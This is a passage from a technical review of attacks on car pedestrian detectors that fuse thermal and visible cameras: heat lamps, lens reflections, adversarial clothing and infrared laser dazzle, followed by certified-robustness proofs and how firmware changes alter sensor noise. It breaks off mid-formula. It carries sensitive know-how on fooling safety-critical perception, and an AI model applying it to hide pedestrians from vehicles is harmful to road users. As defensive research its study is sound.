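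These effects are strong, but the tests made some of them easier to produce. For the equalization tests, the researchers set the Boson to divide its range evenly, to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. For the reflection tests, they used the opposite setting, because dimming the picture also dims the reflections. The two attacks therefore work against each other, and the same camera with the same settings would probably not have shown both at full strength.

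Lens reflections were also much less effective in motion. On a small vehicle moving at walking pace, they fooled Faster R-CNN in 76% of images, YOLOv5 in 28% and YOLOv8 in 24%. According to the slides, reflections in the other two cameras were too faint to trigger any detections. The 98.0% for DAMSDet therefore comes from simulated images based on the one camera that produced strong reflections.

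The paper reports that the heat source had to be close to the camera, although a larger source could work from further away. It doesn't report how many drives the road percentages come from, and successive frames from one drive are far from independent. The outdoor temperatures were between 26°C and 33°C, and the results might well be different on a cold night, when a pedestrian stands out more.

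### Can better processing fix the camera?

Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence for each weakness. Their equalization method looks for the sharp spike that a heat source makes in the histogram and leaves it out when assigning shades of grey. In the earlier example, this would lower the maximum from 14,500 back to about 7,500 and restore the pedestrian's contrast.

According to the paper's introduction, this method cuts the loss in mAP from 50% to 4%. The section on defences instead reports how often Faster R-CNN found one stationary pedestrian in 100 frames at each of four distances, and doesn't include a measurement of mAP loss. The detection rate was 96.3% at the greatest distance, 98.1% at the next and 100% at the two shortest. The 4% may be the 3.7% of frames in which the detector still missed the pedestrian at the greatest distance, but a miss rate for one stationary person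 is not the same as a loss of mAP across a dataset. The slides give only a rise in detection under attack from 0% to 96%, which fits the test better.

The defence seems to do little harm in ordinary scenes. On 565 images that contained only harmless heat sources such as sunlight, the images it produced had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to the output of normal equalization.

For non-uniformity correction, the proposed software counts how long each pixel's estimated offset has been rising without interruption. If the rise lasts too long, the software stops updating that pixel until the offset begins to fall. The software could mistake a person who stands still for an attack. In a five-minute test with a real pedestrian, however, it paused updates for only 3.6 seconds in total because people always move slightly, and Faster R-CNN continued to detect the pedestrian with 92% confidence.

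A reflection always appears on the opposite side of the picture's centre from its source. The third defence therefore finds very hot areas and dims the points opposite them. It removed every false pedestrian in the test. People aren't hot enough to trigger it, but a lorry's exhaust might be. The paper reports no test in which a real pedestrian stood in a dimmed part of the picture.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not test their defences against an adaptive attacker, who would know about the defences and change the attack to get round them. This is a serious omission because all three defences depend on thresholds. The researchers set those thresholds using their own attacks, then tested the defences against the same kind of attack. A 100% success rate in such a test shows that the method works as designed, but is little evidence that the method would stop an attacker who has read the paper.

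They also tested each defence against the attack it was meant to counter, using a thermal-only detector. According to the slides, fixing one weakness alone can make another worse, because a picture with better contrast also shows reflections more clearly. A manufacturer would need to get all three defences working together and then show that the fused detector benefits.

Carmakers may not be able to add these defences themselves, because the processing happens inside the camera. According to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026), the team informs manufacturers of its findings, but its leader, Sara Rampazzi, does not expect to hear back. Buyers may therefore be unable to tell whether a camera has been fixed.

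### Clothes that hide a person from both cameras

Heat lamps disturb the thermal camera but not the visible one. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made clothes that disturb both images at once. The clothes combine printed colours with patches of a material that looks cold to a thermal camera. The researchers chose the pattern with a computer search that tested candidates on three-dimensional models of a person, seen from all sides.

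In simulation, the clothes hid their wearer in 99.6% of cases on average. The researchers then had real clothes made and filmed five volunteers indoors and outdoors, from morning until nightfall. They extracted 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images from 116 videos. The table shows how often each type of detector missed a person.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Adversarial clothes |
|---|---|---|
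| Early fusion | 15.2% | 73.5% |
| Middle fusion | 19.6% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Visible only | 9.4% | 61.2% |
| Thermal only | 11.6% | 64.4% |

On average, the detectors missed 71.0% of people in the adversarial clothes, but they also missed 14.2% of people in ordinary clothes, so the pattern accounts for about 57 percentage points. Part of the error on real images is therefore unrelated to the attack. Simulation alone would not have shown this, because there the detectors missed almost nobody in ordinary clothes. The count is also strict, because a person detected with a confidence of 0.59 counts as missed.

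Late fusion did worst, although engineers often recommend it as the most fault-tolerant design. Keeping the two predictions separate doesn't help when both images are misleading. The difference from the other designs is small, though, and with only five volunteers it could easily be due to chance.

The researchers designed these patterns with full access to the detectors. The patterns' success against other detectors varied widely. In simulation, a pattern made for the middle-fusion detector hid its wearer from an early-fusion detector in 81.8% of cases, but from a pair of separate visible and thermal detectors in just 0.4%. A single pattern optimised against all the types together was more reliable, and also worked against four systems not used to design it in 76.4% to 99.0% of simulated cases. Zhu and colleagues tried eight known defences, including training on adversarial examples, but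 the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time.

Such clothes are a greater concern for security cameras than for cars, because a pedestrian at a crossing has good reason to want to be seen. The study still matters for cars because it shows that one object can have a misleading appearance in both bands. This disproves the general assumption that an attacker cannot fool two cameras at once if they sense very different radiation.

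### Infrared lasers

The physical argument for using a thermal camera is that visible laser light does not reach its sensor, but light from a laser that emits in the camera's own band does. Most published experiments with such lasers come from defence research and concern mid-wave infrared (MWIR) imagers, which are not the type most cars use.

Like a visible camera, an MWIR imager of the kind in these experiments collects charge from incoming photons during each exposure, whose length is called the integration time. *Mitigation of laser dazzle effects on a mid-wave infrared thermal imager* (2019) describes a test of four integration times with a laser shining into the camera. Shorter times reduced the dazzled area, but probably also reduced contrast in the background. If the cube-root law held here, cutting the integration time to a tenth would shrink the spot to 46% of its width, but the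 camera would also collect only a tenth of the radiation from the scene.

Muller, Bruder and Merlat (2024), in *Laser in-band IR countermeasures and assessment of dazzling effects*, found instead that dazzle became weaker with a longer integration time, and also with higher laser power. They conclude that the imager stopped responding in proportion to the radiation and switched into a self-protecting state. These results need not conflict with the earlier ones, because their laser was pulsed and they had removed the camera's lens. With a pulsed laser, a longer integration time can collect more radiation from the scene without collecting much more laser light. Still, shortening the integration time is clearly not a remedy for every laser and every imager.

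Filters can also fail to protect a thermal camera. *Non linear laser dazzling an off band filtered mid infrared image* (2024) reports that a laser dazzled an MWIR imager despite two filters that should have blocked it, since they let through only other wavelengths. No filter blocks perfectly, and if one let through a ten-thousandth of a laser a million times brighter than the saturation level, the light reaching the sensor would still be 100 times too bright. But the title describes the effect as non-linear, so simple leakage may not be the whole explanation. A filter's rating in weak light therefore does not guarantee protection from a powerful laser.

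Automotive LWIR cameras have bolometers, which respond to being warmed, so none of these MWIR results applies to them directly. In particular, nobody can assume that changing the exposure would have the same effect. *Dazzling sensitivity analysis of a microbolometer array* concludes that laser pulses affect such an array mainly by heating it. A visible camera's wells are empty again at the next exposure, but a warm bolometer has to cool. Its excess temperature falls as

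excess after time t = initial excess · e^(−t/τ)

where *τ* is the thermal time constant of the pixel. If *τ* were 10 milliseconds, about 4% of the heat would remain when the next picture came 33 milliseconds later. A pixel heated to 100 times its saturation level would then still be saturated, although the laser had already stopped.

Bolometers also seem easier to damage. *In-band low-power laser dazzle and pixel damage* (2018) reports that a low-power LWIR laser first saturated a bolometer camera's pixels and then damaged them as exposure accumulated. If the gap between saturation and damage is much smaller than in a silicon camera, an attack meant only to dazzle could disable the car's thermal camera for the rest of the journey.

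Infrared lasers of this kind are less common than green pointers, which makes such an attack less likely for now. According to the study of microbolometers, however, laser sources in general have become cheaper and more powerful. These experiments concern sensors and their images, so they do not show how many pedestrians a fused detector would miss.

### Why the two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

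Designers often justify a second sensor by multiplying failure rates. Suppose dazzle makes the visible camera miss the pedestrian with a probability of 0.90, while the thermal camera misses her with a probability of 0.05. If the failures are independent and the car brakes when either camera finds her, the chance that both miss her is

0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045

Now suppose that the attacker can also disturb the thermal camera in 30% of cases, and that the thermal camera then misses her with a probability of 0.80. In the other 70%, its failure rate is still 0.05. The chance that both miss her becomes

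0.90 × (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.90 × 0.275 ≈ 0.25

This is more than five times the first answer. The figure of 0.05 was correct for ordinary driving, but someone is most likely to disturb the thermal camera during an attack that dazzles the other camera. Ordinary driving records wouldn't reveal the error. If one journey in 10,000 involved such an attack, the thermal camera's average failure rate over all journeys would rise only from 0.05 to 0.05002.

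Improving the thermal detector under normal conditions would not help much. Even if it never missed a pedestrian when undisturbed, the joint failure rate would fall only from about 0.25 to 0.22. Halving the share of cases in which the attacker can disturb the thermal camera would reduce the rate to about 0.15. An attacker who could disturb the thermal camera in only one case in 15 would double the original joint failure rate of 0.045.

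The 30% is an invented figure, and no study provides a measured one. The road tests measured how often detectors failed with a heat lamp in place, not how often an attacker could place one. The calculation also favours fusion because it assumes that one working camera is enough, but the fused Faster R-CNN missed most pedestrians even though its visible images were undamaged.

The clothing study shows how much can depend on whether two detectors fail together. The visible detector missed 61.2% of people in the adversarial clothes and the thermal detector missed 64.4%. If the misses were independent, both would fail about 39% of the time, but the same two rates are compatible with a joint failure rate anywhere from 26% to 61%. Zhu and colleagues list the two rates separately, and only a count of the image pairs in which both detectors failed would give the actual joint rate.

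## What can be proved about a fused classifier?

The tests with heat lamps and printed clothes show how particular detectors responded to particular disturbances. They cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried. A robustness certificate can, but only within its stated set of disturbances. If *f* is the classifier, *x* the image and *D* that set, the certificate proves that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in D

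Each proof covers one image and shows only whether its label can change. A classifier that labelled every image "empty road" would be certified on all of them, even the wrongly labelled ones. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified.

For the car at the crossing, *D* would have to contain every white patch, stripe and haze that a laser can add to the visible image. Most published certificates cover far smaller sets. A proof can still cover dazzle, but only if the designer limits how much the visible camera can influence the answer.

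### A vote among noisy copies

The direct way to certify a network is to trace the whole set of disturbances through it, layer by layer, but this takes too much computation for large networks. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on robust object detection, describes such formal verification as not yet applicable to large detectors. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the proof that later work on fusion builds on.

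The method makes many copies of an image and adds random Gaussian noise to every value in each copy. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies a little. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the share of copies given each label can change only a little.

To find out how far, let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the share of votes for the winning label. Let *d* be the Euclidean length of the disturbance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that would lose the most votes, and found that it is one whose label flips at a flat boundary at right angles to the disturbance. Even then, the winner's share cannot fall below

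Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse. The winner keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, which requires the expression in brackets to be positive. The safe radius is therefore

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If *σ* is 0.5 and 99.9% of the copies are labelled "pedestrian", Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.09 and the radius is about 1.5. A disturbance of length 1 could at worst reduce that share to about 86%.

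This formula assumes that all the other votes go to one rival. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on what certificates imply for security, gives the general version, (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)), where *p*₁ is the winner's share of the vote and *p*₂ is the runner-up's.

In practice, the true vote has to be estimated from a finite sample of copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. On photographs from ImageNet, they certified 49% of the test images as correct against any disturbance of length 0.5, but only 12% at length 3. The noise also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. The classifier that did best at length 3 had an ordinary accuracy of 44%, compared with 67% for the one that did best at length 0.5.

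Certifying a single ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *LipNeXt* (2026) objects to this much computation and to the remaining chance of error, which it considers unacceptable where security is critical. It favours networks with a built-in limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how quickly their scores can change. If each score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance and the top score leads the next by 3, the classification cannot change within a radius of 1.5, which can be proved without sampling. For a car facing laser dazzle, though, a 0.1% chance of error is a minor problem compared with the small radius.

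### Why dazzle exceeds the radius

Image classifiers commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, suppose that a laser changes 5% of these values by 0.5. The length of the disturbance is

√(0.05 × 150,528 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

This is about 28 times the radius of 1.5. A disturbance within the radius could change only nine values by 0.5, or three pixels.

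The radius grows with *σ*, but reaching 43 with the same share of votes would require a *σ* of about 14, which is 14 times the whole range from black to white. No classifier could recognise a pedestrian in copies that noisy, so the share of votes would collapse.

Taking more copies doesn't help much either. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the sample supports a radius of just under 4*σ*, or about 1.9 here. The number of copies needed to reach a radius of 43 at this noise level has more than 1,600 digits.

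No proof based on these votes alone can guarantee a radius larger than *R*. Cohen and colleagues showed that for every disturbance longer than *R*, some classifier would produce exactly those votes and still change its answer. The classifier in the car may well cope with dazzle beyond *R*, but proving it requires knowing more about how the classifier works.

Once the attack has begun, the car has only the dazzled picture, so any certificate it computes covers pictures close to that one. If the classifier confidently labels a white patch "empty road", the certificate may show that this wrong answer is very stable.

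### A proof for one lost camera

A fused classifier can be built so that its structure supplies the missing knowledge. Suppose that it computes a thermal score *T* and a visible score *V* for each class, and adds them:

S = T + V, with −B ≤ V ≤ B

The thermal score depends only on the thermal image, and the software cuts off any visible score that goes beyond *B* in either direction. Whatever happens to the visible image, it can lower the leading class by at most *B* and raise a rival by at most *B*. Together these reduce the lead by at most 2*B*:

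final lead ≥ thermal lead − 2B

If the leading thermal class is ahead by more than 2*B*, no visible image can change the answer. This holds for a white patch, a completely white picture and any pattern an attacker might design, because the proof does not depend on the size or shape of the disturbance.

With *B* = 1, the thermal lead has to exceed 2. Suppose the thermal scores are 3.4 for "pedestrian" and 1.0 for "signpost", a lead of 2.4. In the worst case, the visible camera changes them to 2.4 and 2.0, and "pedestrian" still wins by 0.4. If the thermal score for "pedestrian" is only 2.5, the lead is 1.5. The worst-case scores are then 1.5 and 2.0, so "signpost" wins and the proof fails. The classifier might still choose "pedestrian" under a particular laser, but this is not guaranteed.

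A lead of 2 gives softmax odds of about 7.4 to 1, so if *B* is 1, the visible camera can never overturn a thermal preference stronger than that. Setting *B* to 0.5 would protect thermal preferences above 2.7 to 1, and setting it to 2 would protect only those above 55 to 1.

The limit would have helped in the earlier late-fusion example, where the dazzled visible camera pulled the thermal camera's probability of 0.90 down to a combined 0.16. The thermal odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a lead of about 2.2. With *B* = 1, the visible camera can remove only 2 of this, so the combined probability is about 0.55 and the car brakes.

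Some ordinary design choices would invalidate the proof. Software that uses the visible image to align or crop the thermal one would let dazzle affect the thermal score. Early and middle fusion usually mix the images before there is a separate thermal score to protect. In a detector, the limit must also cover every way the visible camera can remove a thermal box. For example, many detectors keep only the most confident of several overlapping boxes, so a more confident false box from the visible image could displace a correct thermal one.

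### What the guarantee costs

The visible camera cannot correct a confident thermal error, because the limit that stops dazzle from overturning a correct thermal answer applies equally when the thermal answer is wrong. Suppose that heat has washed out the thermal image, and the thermal classifier favours "empty road" by 2.4. The visible camera has a clear view of the pedestrian, but with *B* = 1 its score cannot change the answer, so the car does not stop.

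No rule for two cameras can avoid this entirely. A rule that always followed a confident classifier would have to give two answers whenever the thermal and visible classifiers confidently disagreed. Zhou and colleagues suggest using earlier frames as additional evidence in such cases, but have not tested this.

A designer can choose which errors to risk, for example by applying the limit only when the visible camera's output counts against a pedestrian. Dazzle then still cannot hide a pedestrian whom the thermal camera detects with a lead above 2*B*, and a clear visible image can reveal one whom the thermal camera has missed. However, a dazzled image that happens to resemble a pedestrian can make the car brake unnecessarily.

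*Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) contains a related proof for late fusion of two inputs. The proof calculates a safe radius from each model's lead, its weight in the combined answer and a limit on how quickly its scores can change. Larger leads give a larger radius. Either input can change, but the total change must be small, so the proof covers slight damage to both cameras and not the loss of one.

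### Certifying a camera and laser scanner together

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certified detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and records them as a cloud of points. They assumed that an adversary could rotate the car ahead by any angle up to 30 degrees in either direction, or place it at any distance between 10 and 15 metres.

Rotating a car changes too many pixels for a single smoothing certificate, so the researchers divided the 60-degree range into 600 small steps. At each step they ran the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the image and the point cloud, and used the median confidence as the smoothed result. The noise level can differ between the sensors. To cover the angles between steps, they worked out a lower percentile of the noisy results:

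q = Φ(−√((M_x/σ_x)² + (M_p/σ_p)²))

Here *M_x* is the largest distance between any image in the range and the image at the nearest step, and *M_p* is the same distance for the point cloud. *σ_x* and *σ_p* are the two noise levels. If the distances were 0.2 and 0.1 and both noise levels were 0.25, *q* would be about 19%, and the smoothed confidence at every angle would be at least the lowest 19th percentile found at any step. Smaller steps bring *q* closer to 50% and give a stronger guarantee.

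The certificates hold with 95% confidence. They also depend on the assumption that the change within each small step never exceeds the change between its endpoints. The researchers checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

The tests covered four detectors in 62 simulated scenarios for each kind of movement. All four detected every car in the undisturbed test. The table gives the share of scenarios certified over the full range of movement. "Found" means a confidence above 0.8, and "well placed" means the predicted three-dimensional box overlaps the true one by at least half.

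| Detector | Sensors | Found, rotation | Well placed, rotation | Found, distance | Well placed, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results from Huang and colleagues support the claim that fusion can help, but not that adding a sensor reliably does. They conclude that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones, and a fused detector does have the best result in every column. But the camera-only MonoCon beat the fused CLOCs at finding a rotated car, and beat the fused FocalsConv when the distance changed. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, the LiDAR-only SECOND had certificates for well-placed boxes in all scenarios, while CLOCs had them in only 69%. Huang and colleagues say that much depends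 on how the detector combines its inputs.

A detector can have a certified score of zero without having failed. Under the worst rotations found in a search within 10 degrees, the smoothed FocalsConv still placed its box well in every scenario, but the proof was too weak to certify any of them. SECOND's zeros for finding the car do reflect a failure, because its smoothed version fell below the confidence threshold.

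These certificates do not cover the loss of a sensor. They cover changes such as the rotation of the car ahead, where the camera and the LiDAR both still work and record the same new scene. Dazzle leaves the scene unchanged but ruins the camera's image of it. Huang and colleagues believe that their method can extend to any transformation that software can compute from a few parameters, which would include a simulated laser spot. The spot would need at least three parameters, two for position and one for size. With 600 steps for each, the grid would have 216 million points, and 1,000 copies at each point would require 216 billion detector runs for one scene. The certificate would also cover only spots that look like the simulated ones.

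### Counting the changed pixels

A saturated pixel may be very far from its true value, which makes Euclidean distance a poor fit for dazzle. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) instead counts how many elements of each input have changed, regardless of the size of the change. The elements may be pixels, video frames or short pieces of sound. An attacker may change up to a stated number of elements in each input, to any values.

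Their method repeatedly draws a small random sample of elements from each input, runs the fused model on each sample and takes a vote. A changed element can affect the vote only through samples that contain it. Let *u* be the chance that a sample contains no changed element. In the worst case, all the other samples switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by 2(1 − u). Apart from a small rounding term, the answer is therefore safe if

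p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − u)

where *p_A* and *p_B* are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. In practice, Wang and colleagues use cautious estimates of both shares, calculated from the sample.

One test involved recognising emotions from video and sound. Each recording had 108 images and 79,380 pieces of sound, of which each sample kept five and 1,000 respectively. If an attacker changes eight images and eight pieces of sound, *u* is about 0.61 and the winner has to lead by at least 78 percentage points. The method certified a correct answer for more than 40% of the recordings. Randomized ablation, an older method that draws one common sample from the combined inputs, certified none.

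Certified accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could change ten of each, partly because the researchers used only 100 samples per recording. Certification against that attack requires a lead of about 93 points, but even a unanimous vote of 100 samples supports a lead of at most 87 points at the confidence level they used.

The second test combined a colour image with a depth image to find the drivable road. This is closer to the task of a car with visible and thermal cameras, but it shows why the method doesn't cover dazzle. Each image has 465,750 pixels, and a sample keeps 9,000 from the colour image and 1,000 from the depth image. Because the winner's lead cannot exceed 100 points, *u* has to be at least one half. Even if the depth image is untouched, the method can therefore cover at most 35 altered colour pixels, so a laser spot seven pixels across would be too large.

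Sampling fewer visible pixels would allow more of them to change. Wang and colleagues recommend taking a smaller sample from whichever input is easier to attack, and found that this helped in the road test. But if dazzle alters 5% of the visible pixels, a sample can contain at most 13 visible pixels without *u* dropping below one half. A classifier that receives 13 scattered visible pixels is in effect a thermal classifier. If dazzle alters every visible pixel, the only sample size that works is zero, which gives the same result as a visible score with a limit of *B* = 0.

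### Certificates since 2024

Later work has made certificates more flexible, but they still don't cover the loss of a whole image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) argues that smoothing should add different amounts of noise to different input values, because some tolerate noise better than others. A designer could add a lot of noise to the visible image and little to the thermal one. But withstanding the dazzle in the earlier calculation would still take visible noise of about 14 times the range from black to white, so this classifier would also rely on the thermal camera.

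*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines the two ways of measuring a disturbance in certificates that allow both a limited number of changes to discrete elements, such as words, and a limited Euclidean change to an image. The paper also tests MMCert-style sampling on internet memes that are hateful only when picture and caption appear together. Sampling produced no certificates, because removing most of one input also removed the clue that came from the combination. The test set contained only such cases, which are hard for sampling because it works better when the inputs share much of the same evidence.

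A pedestrian usually appears in both the car's visible and thermal images, so a proof can still hold if one is lost. No such proof is possible for the number on a speed-limit sign if the thermal image doesn't show it.

Detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because they output boxes as well as labels. *LipSSD* notes that median smoothing, the technique in COMMIT, provides guarantees for both, but is hard to use in detectors that must respond quickly. The paper instead limits how much the outputs of parts of the network can change for a given change in their inputs, and states that this does not produce a certified detector. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

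### Verification with a learned noise model

All these certificates concern a single input. It matters more whether the car avoids a collision over many successive frames, as each decision changes what its cameras record next. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) addresses this question by dividing perception into two models. An ideal model calculates what the sensor would record in perfect conditions. A noise model, learned from data, then alters that record to resemble a real one.

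Software called Verisig takes a range of starting positions and follows the whole loop of ideal record, noise, controller and movement. It calculates a region that contains every position the vehicle could reach. If that region never touches an obstacle, the vehicle is safe for every starting position in the range, provided the models are right.

Waite and colleagues treat gradual and abrupt noise differently. Blur and changes in contrast vary smoothly, so a network can learn to reproduce them. Lens flare and stray reflections change abruptly, and a continuous network imitates them poorly. For these, a classifier marks the affected values and the software replaces them with a fixed value. In their example of glare, the marked pixels would become white. This closely resembles saturation, although neither of their case studies includes it. They call abrupt noise "adversarial" even when it comes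 from an ordinary shiny surface rather than an attacker.

Their first case study was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The controller estimated the car's position from a grey image of 20 by 30 pixels, but was given its exact speed. The researchers verified that the car reached the top from a range of starting positions under changes in contrast, blur or both. In a separate check on 2,000 simulated runs, replacing the simulator's images with the learned ones changed the position estimate by at most 5% of the track.

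The second case study used real data from a one-tenth-scale model racing car that steers by LiDAR. Controllers that earlier work had verified in simulation had crashed in reality because shiny surfaces reflected the LiDAR's rays and created false gaps in the walls. Waite and colleagues learned a model of these reflections from 115 recorded runs and added a network that removes them. They verified that one controller could safely take a right-hand turn from a narrow range of starting positions.

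How much this proves about the real car depends on the noise model, which the researchers fitted to all 115 runs without holding any out for testing. It reproduced the complete pattern of reflections in 87% of scans. A larger model achieved 100%, but Verisig could handle only models of limited size. The steering commands from modelled and real scans were close on average but sometimes differed by the full 30-degree steering range.

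Waite and colleagues also compared how often four controllers crashed in real and simulated runs, without the network that removes reflections. For the controller they later verified, 90% of real runs and 92% of simulated runs were safe. Another controller crashed in every real run, yet 29% of its simulated runs were safe. The noise model they used for verification overestimated the share of safe runs for all four controllers. A vehicle proved safe under this model could therefore still crash.

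The approach could in principle apply to dazzle, using an ideal thermal image, an ideal visible image and a learned model of saturation, but image size would be a serious obstacle. Verifying Mountain Car took an average of 13 to 17 hours for each small interval of positions and noise levels, and each kind of noise had between 816 and 2,057 intervals. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 250 times as many values as the images in that study. A saturation model learned from recordings would also cover only the lasers and cameras in those recordings, and a change in the camera's processing could make it inaccurate.

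The table lists the assumptions behind each result. The column on the untouched sensor matters most for the car, because only the bounded-score proof allows the visible image to change without limit.

| Result | Disturbance | Untouched sensor | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | Any change up to a small Euclidean length | Not applicable, as there is one image | Gaussian noise that the method adds; no model of the camera's own noise |
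| Bounded visible score | Any visible image at all | Thermal image undisturbed, with a lead above 2*B* | No assumption |
| Late-fusion radius, *Multimodal Negative Learning* | A small total change to both inputs | None required | No noise model; a limit on how quickly scores change |
| COMMIT, Huang and colleagues | Rotation or a change in distance of the car ahead | None required, but both sensors have to keep working | Gaussian noise that the method adds, with a separate level for each sensor |
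| MMCert, Wang and colleagues | A limited number of changed elements in each input, by any amount | None required, but most samples must contain no changed element | No noise model; random sampling |
| Hybrid smoothing, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* | A limited number of discrete changes and a small Euclidean change | None required | Random changes that the method adds |
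| Verified control, Waite and colleagues | Blur and contrast within set ranges, or LiDAR reflections like those recorded | No second imaging sensor; exact speed in Mountain Car | A learned noise model that has to match reality |

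## How can a firmware change invalidate the evidence?

Waite and colleagues could verify a controller only under a noise model fitted to recordings from one sensor. In a camera, much of what such a model describes depends on the firmware, which sets the exposure, suppresses noise and adjusts contrast. The car at the crossing might therefore pass its dazzle tests, then recognise fewer pedestrians after a firmware update that makes the picture look better to people.

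### Where a pixel's noise comes from

Photons arrive at random, so a pixel collects a slightly different number of electrons in each frame even when the scene doesn't change. If the average is *μ* electrons, the standard deviation is √*μ*. The electronics that read the pixel add noise of *r* electrons, in bright and dark areas alike. The amplifier multiplies both by its gain *G*, and rounding to a whole number adds a variance of 1/12. Below saturation, the recorded value therefore has a standard deviation of

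σ = √(G² · (μ + r²) + 1/12)

In the earlier example, light from the pedestrian's coat released 4,000 electrons in a pixel and the gain was 0.37. With a read noise of 10 electrons, the recorded value varies by about 24 around its average of 1,480. Nearly all of this variation comes from the photons. In a dark pixel that collects only 25 electrons, most of it comes from read noise.

Each pixel also has its own small error, part of a fixed pattern that repeats from frame to frame. If one pixel always reads 10 too high, averaging 100 frames cuts the random noise from 24 to 2.4 but leaves the error of 10.

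Clipping removes all the noise from a pixel with a full well, so it reads 9,435 every time, although the formula predicts a standard deviation of about 59. Just below that limit, only the highest readings clip, so the distribution loses its upper tail.

A bolometer has no well of electrons, so the √*μ* rule doesn't apply to the thermal camera, whose fixed pattern also drifts.

### How firmware alters the noise

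Suppose an update shortens the visible camera's exposure from 9 milliseconds to 4 to reduce motion blur, and raises the gain to keep the picture equally bright. The coat pixel now collects about 1,780 electrons instead of 4,000, and its noise rises from about 24 to 36. *RawVLA* (2026), a paper on image processing for robots, explains that extra gain restores the brightness but not the signal-to-noise ratio.

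The same update raises the saturation point. A full well now reads about 21,200, so a reading of 9,435 means the well is less than half full. Software that still used 9,435 as the saturation threshold would reject good pixels. The stripes from a flickering laser would also cover fewer than half as many rows, because their height is proportional to the exposure time.

Denoising often averages each pixel with its neighbours. If the software replaces every pixel with the mean of a 3 by 3 square, the random noise falls to a third. But the squares around two adjacent pixels share six of their nine values, so the remaining errors have a correlation of 0.67. Some denoisers also average successive frames, which correlates the errors over time and can blur a moving pedestrian.

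Tone mapping applies a curve that brightens shadows and compresses highlights, and it multiplies the noise by the slope of the curve. A square-root curve has a slope of 1/(2√*μ*), which cancels the growth of photon noise with brightness and leaves a standard deviation of about ½ at every brightness. With a cube-root curve, the noise in a pixel with 100 electrons is 2.2 times that in a pixel with 10,000. A noise model fitted under one curve would be wrong under the other. A strongly bent curve also makes the noise distribution lopsided, because it stretches low readings more than high ones.

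Merging several exposures makes the noise jump at the brightness where the software switches between them. If the long exposure collects 16 times as much light as the short one, a pixel just bright enough to need the short exposure has four times the relative noise of a slightly darker neighbour. In *SoK*, a review of car camera security, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) point out that merging can also distort fast-moving objects, because the exposures are taken at different times.

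The noise in the thermal camera's non-uniformity correction depends on *ω*, the weight that the correction's running average gives to the latest value. If successive values have independent errors, the standard deviation of the average is √(*ω*/(2 − *ω*)) times that of a single value. Bhupathiraju and colleagues put *ω* at about 0.2 for the InfiRay T2S, which gives a factor of about 0.33. A firmware update that raised *ω* to 0.4 would make the correction follow drift more quickly, but it would also increase the factor to 0.5. Averaging the frames between two corrections can't remove this error, because all of those frames contain the same error.

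An update can also change the processing time. Suppose the thermal image arrives one frame, or 33 milliseconds, later than before. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres in that time, which is 5 pixels if she is half a metre wide and fills 50 pixels. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second and the camera spreads a 50-degree view over 1,000 pixels, the whole scene shifts by about 13 pixels. Fusion software can compensate for a known delay, but an unreported change would leave the two images misaligned.

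*FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw images, notes that errors can accumulate because each step works on the output of the previous one. Testing the steps separately is therefore not enough.

### An alarm set for the old noise

Suppose the car has an alarm for dazzle that fires when a brightness measurement is more than three standard deviations from its expected value. If the noise follows a bell curve, the alarm fires falsely in 0.27% of frames. At 30 frames per second, that is about once every 12 seconds. (A practical alarm might wait for several unusual frames in a row.)

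If an update raises the noise by half, as the shorter exposure did, the old threshold is two of the new standard deviations from the mean. The false-alarm rate rises 17-fold to 4.55%, or more than one false alarm a second. The car might then ignore the alarm, or needlessly discard a good visible image and rely on the thermal camera alone.

Correlation can do more harm than extra noise and is harder to see. To reduce noise, the alarm might average 100 pixels. If every pair of pixels has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their mean is

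(σ² / 100) · (1 + 99ρ)

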